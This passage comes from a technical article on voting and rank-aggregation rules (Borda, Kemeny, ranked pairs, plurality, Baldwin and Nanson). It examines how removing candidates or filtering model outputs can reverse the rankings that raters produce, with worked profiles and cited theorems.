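The fourth method in the article is the Markov method, the basis of Google's PageRank. It models a fan who keeps switching allegiance to a player who has beaten the current favourite, and ranks players by how much of the time the fan supports them. A parameter, usually 0.85, sets how often the fan follows the results rather than picking a player at random. On the same tournament, the method ranks the players 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. The cyclic blocks have swapped the top two, so the method isn't reducible. Without player 5, it ranks the rest 4, 3, 1, 2, an exact reversal, for any parameter above about 0.59. The three properties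 are therefore sufficient but not necessary for a reversal.

### Few matches, and pairs that never meet

Each player has 44 matches in the eleven-rater example, so Chèze and Fieux look for reversals with fewer matches, and find them by letting only some players meet. Five players form a ring in which 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2, 4 beats 3, 5 beats 4 and 1 beats 5, and they play the ring twice with the same results. Then 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5 each meet once more, and the lower-numbered player wins each match.

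The ring alone gives every player the same rating, so the four extra matches determine the ranking. Massey's ratings fall evenly from 2/11 for player 1 to −2/11 for player 5. Deleting player 5 breaks the ring. In each remaining pair of neighbours, the higher-numbered player has two wins and the lower-numbered player has one, so the ratings rise from −1/2 for player 1 to 1/2 for player 4. Colley's method also reverses the order.

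Chèze and Fieux describe this as three matches per player, but three is the number of matches between neighbours. Their Colley matrix implies that each player has five or six matches, which is still far fewer than 44.

The methods differ on this example. By number of wins, players 1 to 4 tie with three each, so there is no order to reverse, and the Markov ranking changes without fully reversing. The example matters for pairwise ratings of model outputs because raters often compare only some of the pairs. A method that corrects for the strength of opponents has to infer how two outputs compare from chains of other comparisons, and a removed output can be a link in one of those chains.

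### How much depends on cycles

Chèze and Fieux point out that they obtained their reversals by adding cycles to a perfect tournament. In a cycle, removing a player helps the player who lost to them and hurts the player who beat them. Chèze and Fieux ask whether it is reasonable to rank players at all from results with so many cycles, and conclude that sport has to accept this because the purpose of a tournament is to produce a ranking.

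The objection has some force against the eleven-rater example, where ten of the eleven orders belong to cyclic blocks. It doesn't explain away Maskin's profile, in which 45 raters order x, z, y and 55 order y, x, z. Majorities there prefer y to x, x to z and y to z, so there is no cycle, but removing z still reverses the Borda order of x and y.

The margins still contain a cycle, though the majorities do not show it. Dividing each candidate's centred Borda score by the number of candidates gives its strength, which is 30 for x, 6⅔ for y and −36⅔ for z. If only strength counted, x would lead y by 23⅓, but y leads x by 10, a difference of 33⅓ in y's favour. The other two margins also differ from the predicted ones by 33⅓, in favour of x against z and of z against y, so the three differences form a cycle. They cancel in the full-list scores. When z is deleted, the 33⅓ in y's favour no longer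 cancels, and it outweighs x's 23⅓ lead in strength.

The Borda count cannot produce a reversal without such a circular part. If every margin equalled the difference between the two candidates' strengths, removing candidates would shrink the gaps in score but never change their signs. So Chèze and Fieux's caveat is right about the source of reversals, though checking a profile for majority cycles is not enough to detect it.

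Their theorem also means that a method free of this reversal must lack at least one of the three properties. They see little appeal in a method that isn't natural, which leaves one of the other two to give up. Rules that satisfy local independence (LIIA) lack one of those two, because they keep the remaining candidates in the same order when the last-placed one is removed.

### Choosing which candidates to delete

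Someone who controls the filter might choose deletions to change the winner. In the seven-rater profile, every candidate can be made to win: y with no deletion, x by deleting w, w by deleting z, and z by deleting x and y. Computer scientists call this interference *control* of an election and study how hard it is to compute.

Zhou, Wang and Guo (2024), in *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates*, consider a chair who knows every ballot and may delete up to a set number of candidates to make a favourite the sole Borda winner. Earlier work had shown that deciding whether this is possible is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the election. The problem remains NP-hard when the number of voters is small and fixed. Zhou and colleagues prove that it is also W[2]-hard in the number of deletions.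 Under standard assumptions, this means that no algorithm can make the rapid growth in computing time depend only on the number of deletions allowed. They also prove that the problem stays hard when voters rank only their top two candidates.

The difficulty is that the favourite has to finish ahead of every remaining rival, and each deletion may help it against one rival but hurt it against another.

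Computational hardness gives little protection on the short lists typical of ranked model outputs, because the problem is tractable when there are few candidates, whatever the number of voters. With eight outputs, there are only 128 ways to keep the favourite and delete any subset of the other seven, and a computer can try them all in an instant. Hardness results also concern worst cases, so particular long lists may be easy. Most importantly, they describe how hard it is to find deletions that make a particular output win. A length filter can change the winner without anyone searching for such deletions.

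Finding deletions that make a given candidate lose is easy even on long lists because, by the gap formula, each deletion changes the gap between two candidates by a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the other deletions. The chair picks a rival, deletes the candidates whose removal most reduces the leader's lead over that rival, up to the limit, and checks whether the rival has caught up. If not, the chair tries the next rival, so the procedure takes at most one check per rival.

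## Which aggregation rules keep the order when a candidate is removed

Many deletions can change a Borda result. Switching to another rule helps against particular kinds of removal, but no rule in common use is safe against all of them.

The economist Kenneth Arrow's condition of *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) requires the collective order of two candidates to depend only on how raters order those two. Around 1950, he proved that with three or more candidates, dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy IIA and also rank a above b whenever every rater does. A dictatorship always copies the order of one particular rater.

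IIA concerns changes in the raters' orders while the list of candidates stays fixed. Blin (1976) suggested that "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" would be a more accurate name. But a rule that never changed the order of the survivors after a removal would also satisfy IIA. It would put a and b in the same order on the full list as on the list {a, b}, where the result depends only on how raters order a and b. By Arrow's theorem, only a dictatorship could meet this condition.

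Suppose a rule ranks candidates by majority when only two remain, and the majority preferences form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Any strict order of all three ranks at least one pair against the majority preference, and removing the third candidate reverses that pair.

Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, checked 17 procedures against the related condition that a sole winner should not become a loser when one of the losers is removed. Only range voting, which picks the candidate with the highest average grade, and majority judgment, which picks the one with the highest median grade, meet it. In both, raters grade candidates instead of ordering them, so removing one candidate leaves the others' grades unchanged. Felsenthal still recommended two procedures that fail the condition, Copeland's and Kemeny's, based on their overall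 record.

For rules that work with orders, the useful question is which candidate someone wants to remove.

### Candidates that every rater puts first or last

Under the Borda count, removing a *unanimous winner*, a candidate that every rater places first, doesn't change the order of the remaining candidates, because none of them earned points for ranking above the winner. Removing a unanimous loser also keeps their order.

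Many scoring rules can reverse the order of the remaining candidates even when the removed candidate came first in every ranking. The Biathlon World Cup gave 60, 54, 48, 43 and 40 points for the first five places, with smaller gaps after that. In the women's individual category of 2013/14, Gabriela Soukalová won both races. Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov (2019), in *How should we score athletes and candidates*, worked out what would have happened if officials had disqualified her. Nadezhda Skardino had finished seventh twice, for 72 points, and Franziska Hildebrand had finished thirteenth and fourth, for 71. Everyone else would have moved up one place in each race, giving Skardino four more points and Hildebrand six, mostly because third place was worth five points more than fourth. Hildebrand would then have finished ahead of Skardino, by 77 points to 76.

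Whether the order is kept depends on how the point scales for different list lengths fit together. Two scales are equivalent if they differ only by multiplying all the points by a positive number or adding the same number to each, since neither change affects a ranking. To keep the order when unanimous losers are removed, a rule needs strictly decreasing points, and its scale for a shorter list must be equivalent to the top part of the longer scale. For unanimous winners, it must be equivalent to the bottom part. Biathlon organizers cut the scale off at the end, which meets the condition for losers but not the one for winners, because 60, 54, 48 is not equivalent to 54, 48, 43.

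Requiring both leaves very little choice. Let last place earn 0 points, the place above it 1 and the next 1 + p. The scale 0, 1, 1 + p must be equivalent to the scale made of the next three values, which starts 1, 1 + p. The only way to get from one to the other is to multiply by p and add 1, so the fourth value is 1 + p + p². Continuing like this, the j-th place among m candidates earns

1 + p + p² + … + p^(m − j − 1) points, with 0 for last place.

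Kondratev and colleagues call these the *geometric scoring rules*. The gap in points between neighbouring places is p times the gap below it. For four candidates, p = 1 gives the Borda scale 3, 2, 1, 0, while p = 2 gives 7, 3, 1, 0 and p = ½ gives 1.75, 1.5, 1, 0. Laplace had already proposed the scale 8, 4, 2, 1, which is equivalent to the one for p = 2. As p grows without limit, the rule ranks candidates as the Olympic medal table does, by first places, with second places used only to break ties. As p approaches 0, it ranks candidates by how rarely they come last.

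The Borda count is the only rule in this family that satisfies *reversal symmetry*, meaning that a sole winner is never the sole winner again after every rater's order is reversed. A developer who mainly wants to find one excellent output might still prefer a larger p.

Ordinary plurality keeps the order of the remaining candidates when a unanimous loser is removed, because nobody's first-place count changes. It can fail when a unanimous winner is removed, because the winner held every first place and the other candidates were tied at zero. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly drops every candidate whose Borda score is at or below the average, fails for unanimous losers. With n voters, adding a unanimous loser raises every other candidate's score by n but the average by only n/2, so a candidate who would have been dropped in the first round may stay in.

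These protections are real but narrow, since a filter will seldom reject exactly the output that every rater put last.

### Dominated candidates

Under plurality, removing a dominated candidate never changes the order of the rest. A dominated candidate has no first places, because there is another candidate that every rater prefers to it, so removing it leaves the other candidates' scores unchanged.

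No other scoring rule can promise this, and two groups of raters are enough to show why for three candidates. Let first place earn 1 point, second place q and third place 0. As in Maskin's profile, a share s of the raters order x, z, y and the rest order y, x, z, so x dominates z. Then x scores s + q(1 − s) per rater and y scores 1 − s. On the full list, x leads if

s > (1 − q)/(2 − q).

Suppose a share s of voters rank the candidates x, z, y and the rest rank them y, x, z. A scoring rule gives 1 point for first place, q for second and 0 for third. With all three candidates, x leads y if s is above (1 − q)/(2 − q). Without z, x leads only if s is above one half, so removing z reverses x and y whenever s is between these two thresholds. Under the Borda count (q = ½), that range runs from one third to one half. Lowering q to 0.1 narrows it to between about 47 and 50 per cent, and in this example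 only plurality (q = 0) eliminates it.

The result extends beyond scoring rules. In *A simple characterization of plurality rule*, Ching (1996) considered every rule for electing one or more winners that treats all raters alike, treats all candidates alike, and satisfies *reinforcement*. Reinforcement means that if two separate groups of raters elect some of the same candidates, the two groups together must elect exactly those shared candidates. Among these rules, only plurality always keeps the same winners when a dominated candidate is removed. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) recounts that Richelson's earlier characterization, in *A characterization result for the plurality rule* (1978), also required continuity, which Ching showed to be unnecessary.

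Plurality keeps the order when a dominated candidate is removed, but it ignores everything a rater wrote below first place. In the 21-voter profile from the Stanford Encyclopedia, the first-place counts are 8 for A, 7 for B, 6 for C and 0 for the dominated candidate D. Removing D leaves A, B, C in that order, whereas under the Borda count it would swap B and C. But plurality ranks A first even though 13 of the 21 raters put A last. Small panels can also produce ties. If five raters order eight outputs, at least three outputs get no first places, and plurality cannot separate them.

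Another option, which gives up reinforcement, is to delete all dominated candidates first and then apply any rule to the rest. The result is the same even if a filter has already removed some of the dominated candidates, because dominance is transitive. If d dominates z and z dominates b, then d also dominates b, so b is still deleted when z is missing. In the seven-rater profile, this procedure always deletes z, so the Borda count returns w, x, y whether or not z was on the original list. The procedure is consistent because it ignores the positions of dominated candidates, but its consistency doesn't show that those positions should be ignored.

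### The candidate ranked first or last collectively

After a ranking is complete, the top candidate may turn out to be unavailable, or someone may want to cut the bottom one. In 1988, the economist Peyton Young defined a condition for these cases called *local independence of irrelevant alternatives* (LIIA). It requires that removing the candidate ranked first or last in the collective ranking leaves the order of the others unchanged.

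Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022), in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, split LIIA into a top half, where removing the first-placed candidate must keep the order of the rest, and a bottom half, which requires the same for the last-placed candidate. Ranking by plurality or Borda scores fails both. A rule can meet either half by building its order from that end. For example, one rule puts the highest Borda scorer first, deletes it, rescores the rest to find the second, and so on. Removing the winner only skips the first step, so the rest keep their order. However, this rule fails the bottom half. On the seven-rater profile it gives y, w, x, z, but without z it gives w, x, y, so the winner still drops to last. Rules that repeatedly eliminate the lowest scorer meet the bottom half, but they can violate monotonicity.

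*Kemeny's rule*, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, meets both halves. It works as follows:

1. List every possible collective order.
2. For each one, count the disagreements. Placing a above b costs N(b,a), one for each rater who has them the other way round.
3. Choose the order with the fewest disagreements in total. There may be more than one.

Kemeny's rule picks the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the raters. For the seven-rater profile, that order is w, x, y, z, with 14 disagreements. The next best order, x, y, z, w, has 15, and the Borda order, y, x, w, z, has 19. Without z, Kemeny's rule returns w, x, y, so the remaining candidates keep their order.

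The Kemeny rule satisfies LIIA because it minimizes total disagreement. If z is last in the best order, the disagreements involving z have the same total however the candidates above it are arranged. A better arrangement of those candidates would therefore give a better full order, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies to a candidate in first place and can be repeated, so removing any number of candidates from the top and bottom of a Kemeny order leaves the rest in the same order.

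Young also proved that Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies LIIA, treats raters alike and candidates alike, returns any order that all raters share, and satisfies reinforcement. Reinforcement means that if two groups of raters have some best orders in common, the merged group has exactly those as its best orders. Because this applies to whole orders and not to winners alone, Kemeny's rule can rank the same candidate first in two groups and a different one first when the groups are combined. Kondratev and colleagues consider this its worst fault for sport.

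The best-known drawback of the Kemeny rule is that finding an optimal order is NP-hard. Checking that a proposed order is optimal is also hard in general, so outsiders can't easily audit a long ranking. But eight model outputs have only 40,320 possible orders, which a computer can go through almost instantly.

*Ranked pairs*, a rule proposed by the economist Nicolaus Tideman, avoids the search:

1. List the pairwise majorities from largest to smallest.
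2. Accept each in turn, unless it would form a cycle with majorities already accepted.
3. Read the order off the accepted majorities.

In the seven-rater profile, y beats z by 7 to 0, so the rule accepts that victory first. It then accepts the three 5-to-2 victories of w over x, x over y and x over z. These four victories give the order w, x, y, z. The rule rejects the two remaining majorities, y over w and z over w, both 4 to 3, because they contradict that order. Without z, the same steps give w, x, y.

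Ranked pairs also satisfies LIIA if it breaks ties between equal majorities in a fixed way. It rejects a majority victory only when a chain of accepted victories points the other way. A chain that passes through z needs an accepted victory over z and an accepted victory by z. If z finishes last, it has no accepted victories, and if it finishes first, no other candidate has an accepted victory over it, so no chain passes through z in either case. The rule therefore makes the same decisions about the remaining candidates when z is removed.

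Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs both lack reducibility, one of Chèze and Fieux's three properties, because adding a cyclic block of orders can change their results. For example, if one rater has the order 1, 2, 3 and two copies of the block built from 3, 2, 1 are added, the Borda count still returns 1, 2, 3. Kemeny's rule instead gives a tie for best between 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3, and ranked pairs returns one of these two, depending on how it breaks the tie.

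### Candidates outside the top majority cycle

The *top cycle* is the smallest group of candidates in which each member beats everyone outside the group by a majority. *Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superpositions* (Shvydun, 2015) calls it the minimal dominant set. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the group.

Kemeny's rule always ranks every member of such a group above everyone else, a well-known fact that *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) proves in its appendix. Reordering the members then doesn't change the number of disagreements with the input rankings over member-outsider pairs. Removing outsiders therefore leaves the order of the members unchanged, although it may change the order of the remaining outsiders. Ranked pairs gives the same guarantee because no outsider beats a member, so a chain of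 majorities that leaves the group can never return to it.

Under the Borda count, removing a candidate outside the top cycle can change the winner. In the Stanford profile, C beats A, B and D head-to-head, so C alone forms the top cycle, yet removing D changes which of B and C finishes first.

If a profile has no majority cycles and no tied majorities, Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs both return the majority order for the full list of candidates and for every shorter list, so removing candidates never reverses the order of the rest. Maskin's profile meets these conditions. Both rules rank y first, x second and z third, and they keep y ahead of x when z is removed.

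### Near-duplicates

Tideman introduced *independence of clones* in 1987. Roughly, if every rater places a group of candidates next to one another, replacing that group with one of its members should not change the ranking of the rest. Researchers have since applied the idea to reward models.

Meeting LIIA does not ensure this. Consider 13 raters and three candidates:

| Raters | Order, best first |
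|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a |
| 5 | c, a, b |

Here a beats b by 9 to 4, c beats a by 9 to 4, and b beats c by 8 to 5. Every ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities. Kemeny's rule gives c, a, b, which contradicts only the smallest, b over c.

If we now add c′, a slightly worse copy of c that every rater places directly below c, Kemeny's rule switches to b, c, c′, a. This is because ranking c and c′ above b goes against two majorities with margins of 3 each, for a total of 6, while ranking b above a goes against only one, with a margin of 5. Deleting c′ then moves b from first place to last.

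Ranked pairs returns c, c′, a, b with the copy and c, a, b without it. It uses each majority separately, so duplicating a victory doesn't make it stronger. The Borda count ranks c first in both cases, but removing the copy changes the order of the other two from b, a to a, b.

Plurality is safe in this example because c′ is dominated. If some raters preferred c′ to c, the two would split their first places, and removing one could change the winner. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (2026) shows that, among rules that treat all raters alike, treat all candidates alike and satisfy reinforcement for winners, plurality is the only one unaffected by a clone that every rater places directly below the original. The theorem doesn't apply to ranked pairs because ranked pairs doesn't satisfy reinforcement.

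### The rules compared

In the table, "kept" means that the removal never changes the order of the remaining candidates, and "can change" means that it does for at least one profile. When the removed candidate is outside the top cycle, the entries refer to the order within the cycle. The geometric column covers finite values of p other than 1.

| Removed candidate | Plurality | Borda | Geometric | Kemeny | Ranked pairs |
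|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous loser | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Unanimous winner | can change | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Dominated | kept | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Collectively first | can change | can change | can change | kept | kept |
| Collectively last | can change | can change | can change | kept | kept |
| Outside the top cycle | can change | can change | can change | kept | kept |
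| Clone | can change | can change | can change | can change | kept |

Ranked pairs has the most guarantees, but reversals under it are not necessarily rare. The table doesn't show how often each kind of removal occurs, or in how many profiles the order changes when an entry is marked "can change".

### A dominated candidate in the middle

The entry for dominated candidates is the one that matters most for filtering, because a dominated output looks like such a safe thing to drop. Twenty raters are enough to show Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs failing on it:

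| Raters | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 5 | y, d, z, x |
| 6 | x, y, d, z |
| 6 | d, z, x, y |
| 3 | d, y, z, x |

All 20 place d above z. The pairwise counts and their sums, the Borda scores, are:

| | above d | above y | above x | above z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | – | 9 | 14 | 20 | 43 |
| y | 11 | – | 8 | 14 | 33 |
| x | 6 | 12 | – | 6 | 24 |
| z | 0 | 6 | 14 | – | 20 |

Ranked pairs first accepts d over z. It then accepts the 14–6 majorities for d over x, y over z and z over x. These put y above z and z above x, so the rule rejects the 12–8 majority for x over y. Finally, it accepts the 11–9 majority for y over d, which gives the order y, d, z, x.

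Without z, there is no chain from y to x. The rule accepts d over x and then x over y, so it must now reject y over d. The result is d, x, y. Removing an output that every rater considered worse than d has moved y from first place to last.

Kemeny's rule makes the same switch. Without z, the order d, x, y has 25 disagreements and y, d, x has 27. Inserting z between d and x in the order y, d, x adds only 12 disagreements, because 14 raters put z below y and 14 put it above x. Inserting z anywhere in d, x, y adds at least 20. The totals become 39 for y, d, z, x and 45 for the best order that keeps d, x, y.

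The Borda count, which did badly on the seven-rater profile, ranks d, y, x with or without z. The scores without z are 23, 19 and 18. So neither kind of rule is always safer when the filter removes dominated candidates.

LIIA does not cover the removal of z, because z is third in the collective order. A dominated candidate always comes below its dominator in a Kemeny order, a result that *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (2023) calls the Always theorem. This means z must come below d, but it can still come above x. Removing y from the top or x from the bottom keeps the others in order, as LIIA guarantees, and removing d does too. Of the four candidates, only z, the dominated one, changes the order of the others when removed.

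The guarantee for candidates outside the top cycle doesn't apply to z either, because z is in the cycle (z beats x, x beats y and y beats z). z isn't a clone of d, because three raters place y between z and d.

LIIA applies only if the rule that ranks the remaining candidates also ranked the removed candidate last. A developer could easily miss this because z comes last by Borda score. They might drop z for that reason, rank the rest by Kemeny's rule and expect LIIA to preserve their order.

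## Repeated elimination and the loss of monotonicity

Some procedures use the raters' orders to decide which candidates to prune. They score the full list, drop the weakest candidates, rescore the rest and repeat until one candidate is left or all the remaining ones tie. Candidates that stay in longer rank higher. Removing the last-placed candidates in advance doesn't change how these procedures order the rest, but the procedures can violate *monotonicity*, the condition that moving a candidate up in some raters' orders, with nothing else changed, never harms it.

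Three such rules use Borda scores:

- *Baldwin's rule*, from 1926, drops the lowest scorer in each round, or all of them if several tie for lowest.
- *Nanson's rule*, from the 1880s, drops every candidate whose score is at or below the average.
- The *strict Nanson rule* drops only the candidates below the average.

On the seven-rater profile, all three rules first drop z, which leaves w with 8 points, x with 7 and y with 6. The average is 7. Baldwin's rule and the strict Nanson rule then drop y, and w beats x by 5 to 2, so the final order is w, x, y, z. Nanson's rule drops both x and y because x's score equals the average, so w wins a round earlier and x and y tie for second place.

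Felsenthal and Nurmi report in *Monotonicity violations by Borda's elimination and Nanson's rules* that many authors describe Nanson's rule as if it were the strict version, which drops only candidates below the average score. The mistake can change the winner. In one of their profiles, the rankings of 28 raters give candidate a 28 points, b 30 and c 26 in the first round. The average is 28, so Nanson's rule, which also drops candidates at the average, eliminates a and c and elects b. The strict version drops only c, and a then beats b by 15 to 13.

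### Why a Condorcet winner survives

A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every other candidate, so its centred Borda score, the sum of those margins, is also positive. Its score is therefore above average, and none of the three rules eliminates it. Removing other candidates doesn't change its margins over those that remain, so the same holds in every round until it wins.

Goto and Nakada prove a converse for *recursive Borda rules*, which use only the current Borda scores to decide which candidates to drop and always drop at least the lowest scorers. Such a rule elects every Condorcet winner if and only if it never drops a candidate with an above-average score. Their proof shows that for any candidate with a positive centred score, there is another profile with proportional scores in which that candidate is the Condorcet winner. A rule that uses only the scores must treat the two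 profiles alike, so it has to keep every candidate above the average. Baldwin's rule drops the fewest candidates possible within this limit, and Nanson's drops the most.

A filter that keeps the top four of eight outputs by Borda score can eliminate the Condorcet winner, because five outputs could score above the average and the Condorcet winner could rank fifth.

### How extra support can cause a loss

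The ordinary Borda count is monotone on a fixed list. Moving a candidate up in one rater's order gives it one point for each candidate it passes and takes one point from each of those, while all other scores stay the same. Its lead over every rival therefore never shrinks.

Baldwin's rule uses the same scores, but a change in the scores can also change which candidate leaves. Felsenthal and Nurmi illustrate this with a profile of 20 raters that they credit to Fishburn:

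| Raters | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 5 | b, c, a |
| 8 | a, b, c |
| 5 | c, a, b |
| 2 | c, b, a |

The scores are a 21, b 20 and c 19. Baldwin's rule drops c, and a beats b by 13 to 7.

Now suppose the last two raters move a above b, changing their order to c, a, b. The scores become a 23, b 18 and c 19, so the rule drops b instead of c. In the final round a loses to c by 12 to 8, so a lost because two raters ranked it higher.

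The majorities form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Candidate a therefore wins if its last opponent is b and loses if its last opponent is c. The two raters took two points from b, which had been only one point ahead of c, so b was eliminated and a lost to c.

A candidate can also win because raters moved it down. Felsenthal and Nurmi give a profile of 29 raters in which a scores 28, b 32 and c 27. Baldwin's rule drops c, and a beats b by 15 to 14. If two raters change their ranking from b, c, a to c, b, a, b's score falls to 30 and c's rises to 29. The rule now drops a, so b faces c and wins by 16 to 13.

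New raters can have the same effect. Suppose five raters order a, b, c, four order b, c, a and four order c, a, b. The scores are 14, 13 and 12, so c is eliminated and a then beats b. If two more raters join and both order a, c, b, then b has the lowest score and is eliminated instead. In the final comparison c beats a by 8 to 7, so the new raters have made their first choice lose by joining.

### When failures occur

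Neither Baldwin's rule nor Nanson's can fail in this way when there is a Condorcet winner. Both rules elect that candidate, and moving it up only strengthens its majorities. Moving a losing candidate down doesn't weaken those majorities either.

Felsenthal and Nurmi prove that Nanson's rule never violates monotonicity when there are three candidates. Moving the winner up cannot raise anyone else's score, and the average stays the same, so the first round still eliminates every candidate it eliminated before. The winner then faces the same opponent as before or none. In the 20-rater profile, b and c both score at or below the average of 20 before and after the change, so a wins both times.

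This protection disappears with four candidates. In another of their examples, 43 raters give candidate a 84 points, b 65, c 67 and d 42. The average is 64.5, so Nanson's rule drops d. The remaining scores are then 50 for a, 37 for b and 42 for c, with an average of 43, so b and c are eliminated together and a wins. If five raters who ranked the candidates b, a, c, d move a to the top, b's first-round score falls to 60, below the average, and b is eliminated with d. Candidate a then faces c alone and loses 22 to 21. Before the change, b had survived the first round by half a point, and its presence in the second round had kept c below the average.

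Baldwin's rule elects c in the original profile, and c would still win with any amount of extra support. Felsenthal and Nurmi also found profiles where Baldwin's rule violates monotonicity and Nanson's does not, and others where both do, so neither rule is always safer with four or more candidates.

They quote a calculation by Smaoui and colleagues of how often a three-candidate profile is open to such a failure, in either direction. The calculation assumes a very large electorate in which every division of the voters among the six possible orders is equally likely. The share of profiles open to failure is 4.4 per cent for Baldwin's rule, 5.7 per cent for plurality with a runoff and 11.7 per cent for a rule that repeatedly drops the candidate with the most last places.

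The figure for Baldwin's rule looks small mainly because 93.75 per cent of profiles have a Condorcet winner under this assumption, and the rule fails only in the other 6.25 per cent. About 70 per cent of those remaining profiles are vulnerable. Felsenthal and Nurmi knew of no estimates for more than three candidates. They noticed that nearly all their examples were very close contests, and they conjecture that failures are more likely in such contests. If they are right, failures may also be more likely when ranking several good outputs of the same model, where close scores are to be expected.

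### Other point scales

Smith (1973) showed in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* that rules that repeatedly drop the lowest scorer violate monotonicity, no matter which scoring rule they use to assign points.

A sketch for three candidates shows why. In many copies of the cyclic block a, b, c; b, c, a; c, a, b, all three candidates tie under every scoring rule, while the majorities form the same cycle as before. A few extra raters can then put c just behind b, and b behind a. The rule drops c, and a wins. If some of these raters have b directly above a, swapping the two takes points from b, and with enough swaps b falls behind c. A scoring rule may give two neighbouring places equal points, but it can't give all three places equal points, so some of the swaps always change the scores.

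Smith also found, as Goto and Nakada report, that Borda scores are the only scores for which this kind of elimination always elects the Condorcet winner. The 21-voter profile from the Stanford Encyclopedia shows how plurality scores fail. C is the Condorcet winner, but a rule that drops the candidate with the fewest first-place votes removes D and then C, and elects B. Baldwin's rule also starts by dropping D, which puts C ahead of B and leaves A last. It then drops A, and C beats B by 11 to 10. The ordinary Borda count ranks B first on the full list, so the reversal caused by removing D lets Baldwin's rule elect the Condorcet winner.

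Kemeny's rule, which minimizes disagreements with the raters, keeps its order when the last-place candidate is removed and is still monotone. When one rater moves a above b, every collective order with a above b has one fewer disagreement and every other order has one more. Such moves help the orders with a on top at least as much as any other order, so if one of those was best before, one of them still is. Unlike Baldwin's rule, Kemeny's doesn't eliminate candidates in rounds, so extra support for a candidate can't change who is removed early.

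### Equal scores, opposite orders

Goto and Nakada give a small example of how much a first-round score leaves out. It has two profiles of three raters each:

| Rater | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z | x, z, y |
| 2 | x, y, z | y, x, z |
| 3 | y, z, x | y, x, z |

In both profiles, x and y have 4 points each and z has 1 (+2, +2 and −4 on the centred scale). Baldwin's rule, Nanson's rule and the strict Nanson rule all drop z, then rank x above y in the first profile and y above x in the second.

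The margins against z explain this. In the first profile, x beats z by 1 and y beats z by 3. When z is removed, each survivor's centred score falls by its margin over z, so x ends with +1 and y with −1. In the second profile the two margins are swapped, and the result is reversed. In both profiles, the candidate that falls behind is the one that all three raters place above z, which fits the general rule that a dominator loses the most when the candidate it dominates is removed.

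The same gap in information stops these rules from satisfying one of the standard axioms for the Borda count. That axiom, *consistency*, says that if two separate groups both rank a at least as high as b, the combined group must do so too, and must rank a strictly higher if either group did. Goto and Nakada show that no recursive Borda rule satisfies it. Their example begins with six raters:

| Raters | Order, best first |
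|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a |
| 1 | c, a, b |

The rule drops c, and a beats b 4 to 2. Then twelve raters join, four with each of the orders b, a, c; c, b, a; and a, c, b. On their own, these twelve produce a three-way tie, so under consistency they should make no difference. The rule still drops c in the combined group, but eight of the twelve new raters prefer b to a, so b now wins 10 to 8.

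Goto and Nakada therefore ask for less. They keep two of the axioms that characterize the Borda count. *Neutrality* requires a rule to treat all candidates alike, and *cancellation* requires a complete tie when every pairwise contest is tied. To these they add three weaker or new conditions:

- **Weak faithfulness.** If there is only one rater, that rater's favourite survives the first round.
- **Bottom consistency.** If two groups would both drop a candidate, so does the combined group. If they would drop exactly the same candidates, the combined group drops those and no others. A group that ties all the candidates has no effect on whom another group drops.
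- **Bottom independence.** After the bottom candidates leave, the rule ranks the rest as it would if they had been the whole list.

The five conditions together characterize a class that Goto and Nakada call regular recursive Borda rules. In each round, such a rule drops every candidate whose Borda score is at or below some cut-off, which is never above the average score. None of the conditions involves Borda scores or Condorcet winners, but together they imply that the rule must use Borda scores and elect a Condorcet winner if there is one.

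Extra conditions separate the three rules. Baldwin's rule is the only one in the class that guarantees that if two groups agree on some of the candidates to drop, the combined group drops exactly those. Nanson's rule always drops a candidate that ties head to head with every other candidate, while the strict Nanson rule keeps it unless all the candidates tie. To single out the strict rule, Goto and Nakada also require that a candidate that survives in both groups survives in the combined group, unless all the candidates tie there.

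These results give a principled reason to use Borda scores for repeated pruning. They don't guarantee that extra support never hurts a candidate, because Baldwin's and Nanson's rules satisfy all five conditions and still violate monotonicity.

### Knockouts and the dominated winner

A *knockout* eliminates candidates without scoring the whole list. Two candidates meet in a majority vote, the loser leaves, and the winner meets the next candidate on a fixed schedule. Johnson gives an example with three raters:

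| Rater | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | w, x, z, y |
| 2 | y, w, x, z |
| 3 | x, z, y, w |

First w beats x, then y beats w, and finally z beats y, each time by 2 to 1. So z wins, although all three raters place x above z. Johnson calls this the *dominated-winner paradox*, and it was the first of the five paradoxes Fishburn examined in *Paradoxes of Voting*. The Borda scores for the same orders are x 6, w 5, y 4 and z 3, so the knockout winner comes last under the Borda count.

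The paradox needs at least four candidates. Some candidate w has to eliminate the dominator x before x is compared with z. Every rater places x above z, so the majority that prefers w to x also prefers w to z. A fourth candidate therefore has to eliminate w before w is compared with z.

Larger panels can also elect a candidate that every voter ranks below another. In a handbook chapter on voting procedures, Brams and Fishburn describe 13 voters, of whom four rank the candidates a, x, b, c and the other nine are split between c, a, x, b and b, c, a, x. If the candidates enter a series of pairwise votes in the order a, c, b, x, then c beats a, b beats c, and x beats b. So x wins, although all 13 voters prefer a to x.

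A knockout with a fixed schedule can elect a dominated candidate, but it is monotone, because moving the winner up does not change the contests between other candidates and can only help the winner in its own. Baldwin's and Nanson's rules, which eliminate candidates by Borda score, are not monotone, but they never elect a dominated candidate. A candidate that dominates another has the higher Borda score as long as both remain, so neither rule can eliminate it and keep the other.

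### Removing dominated candidates first

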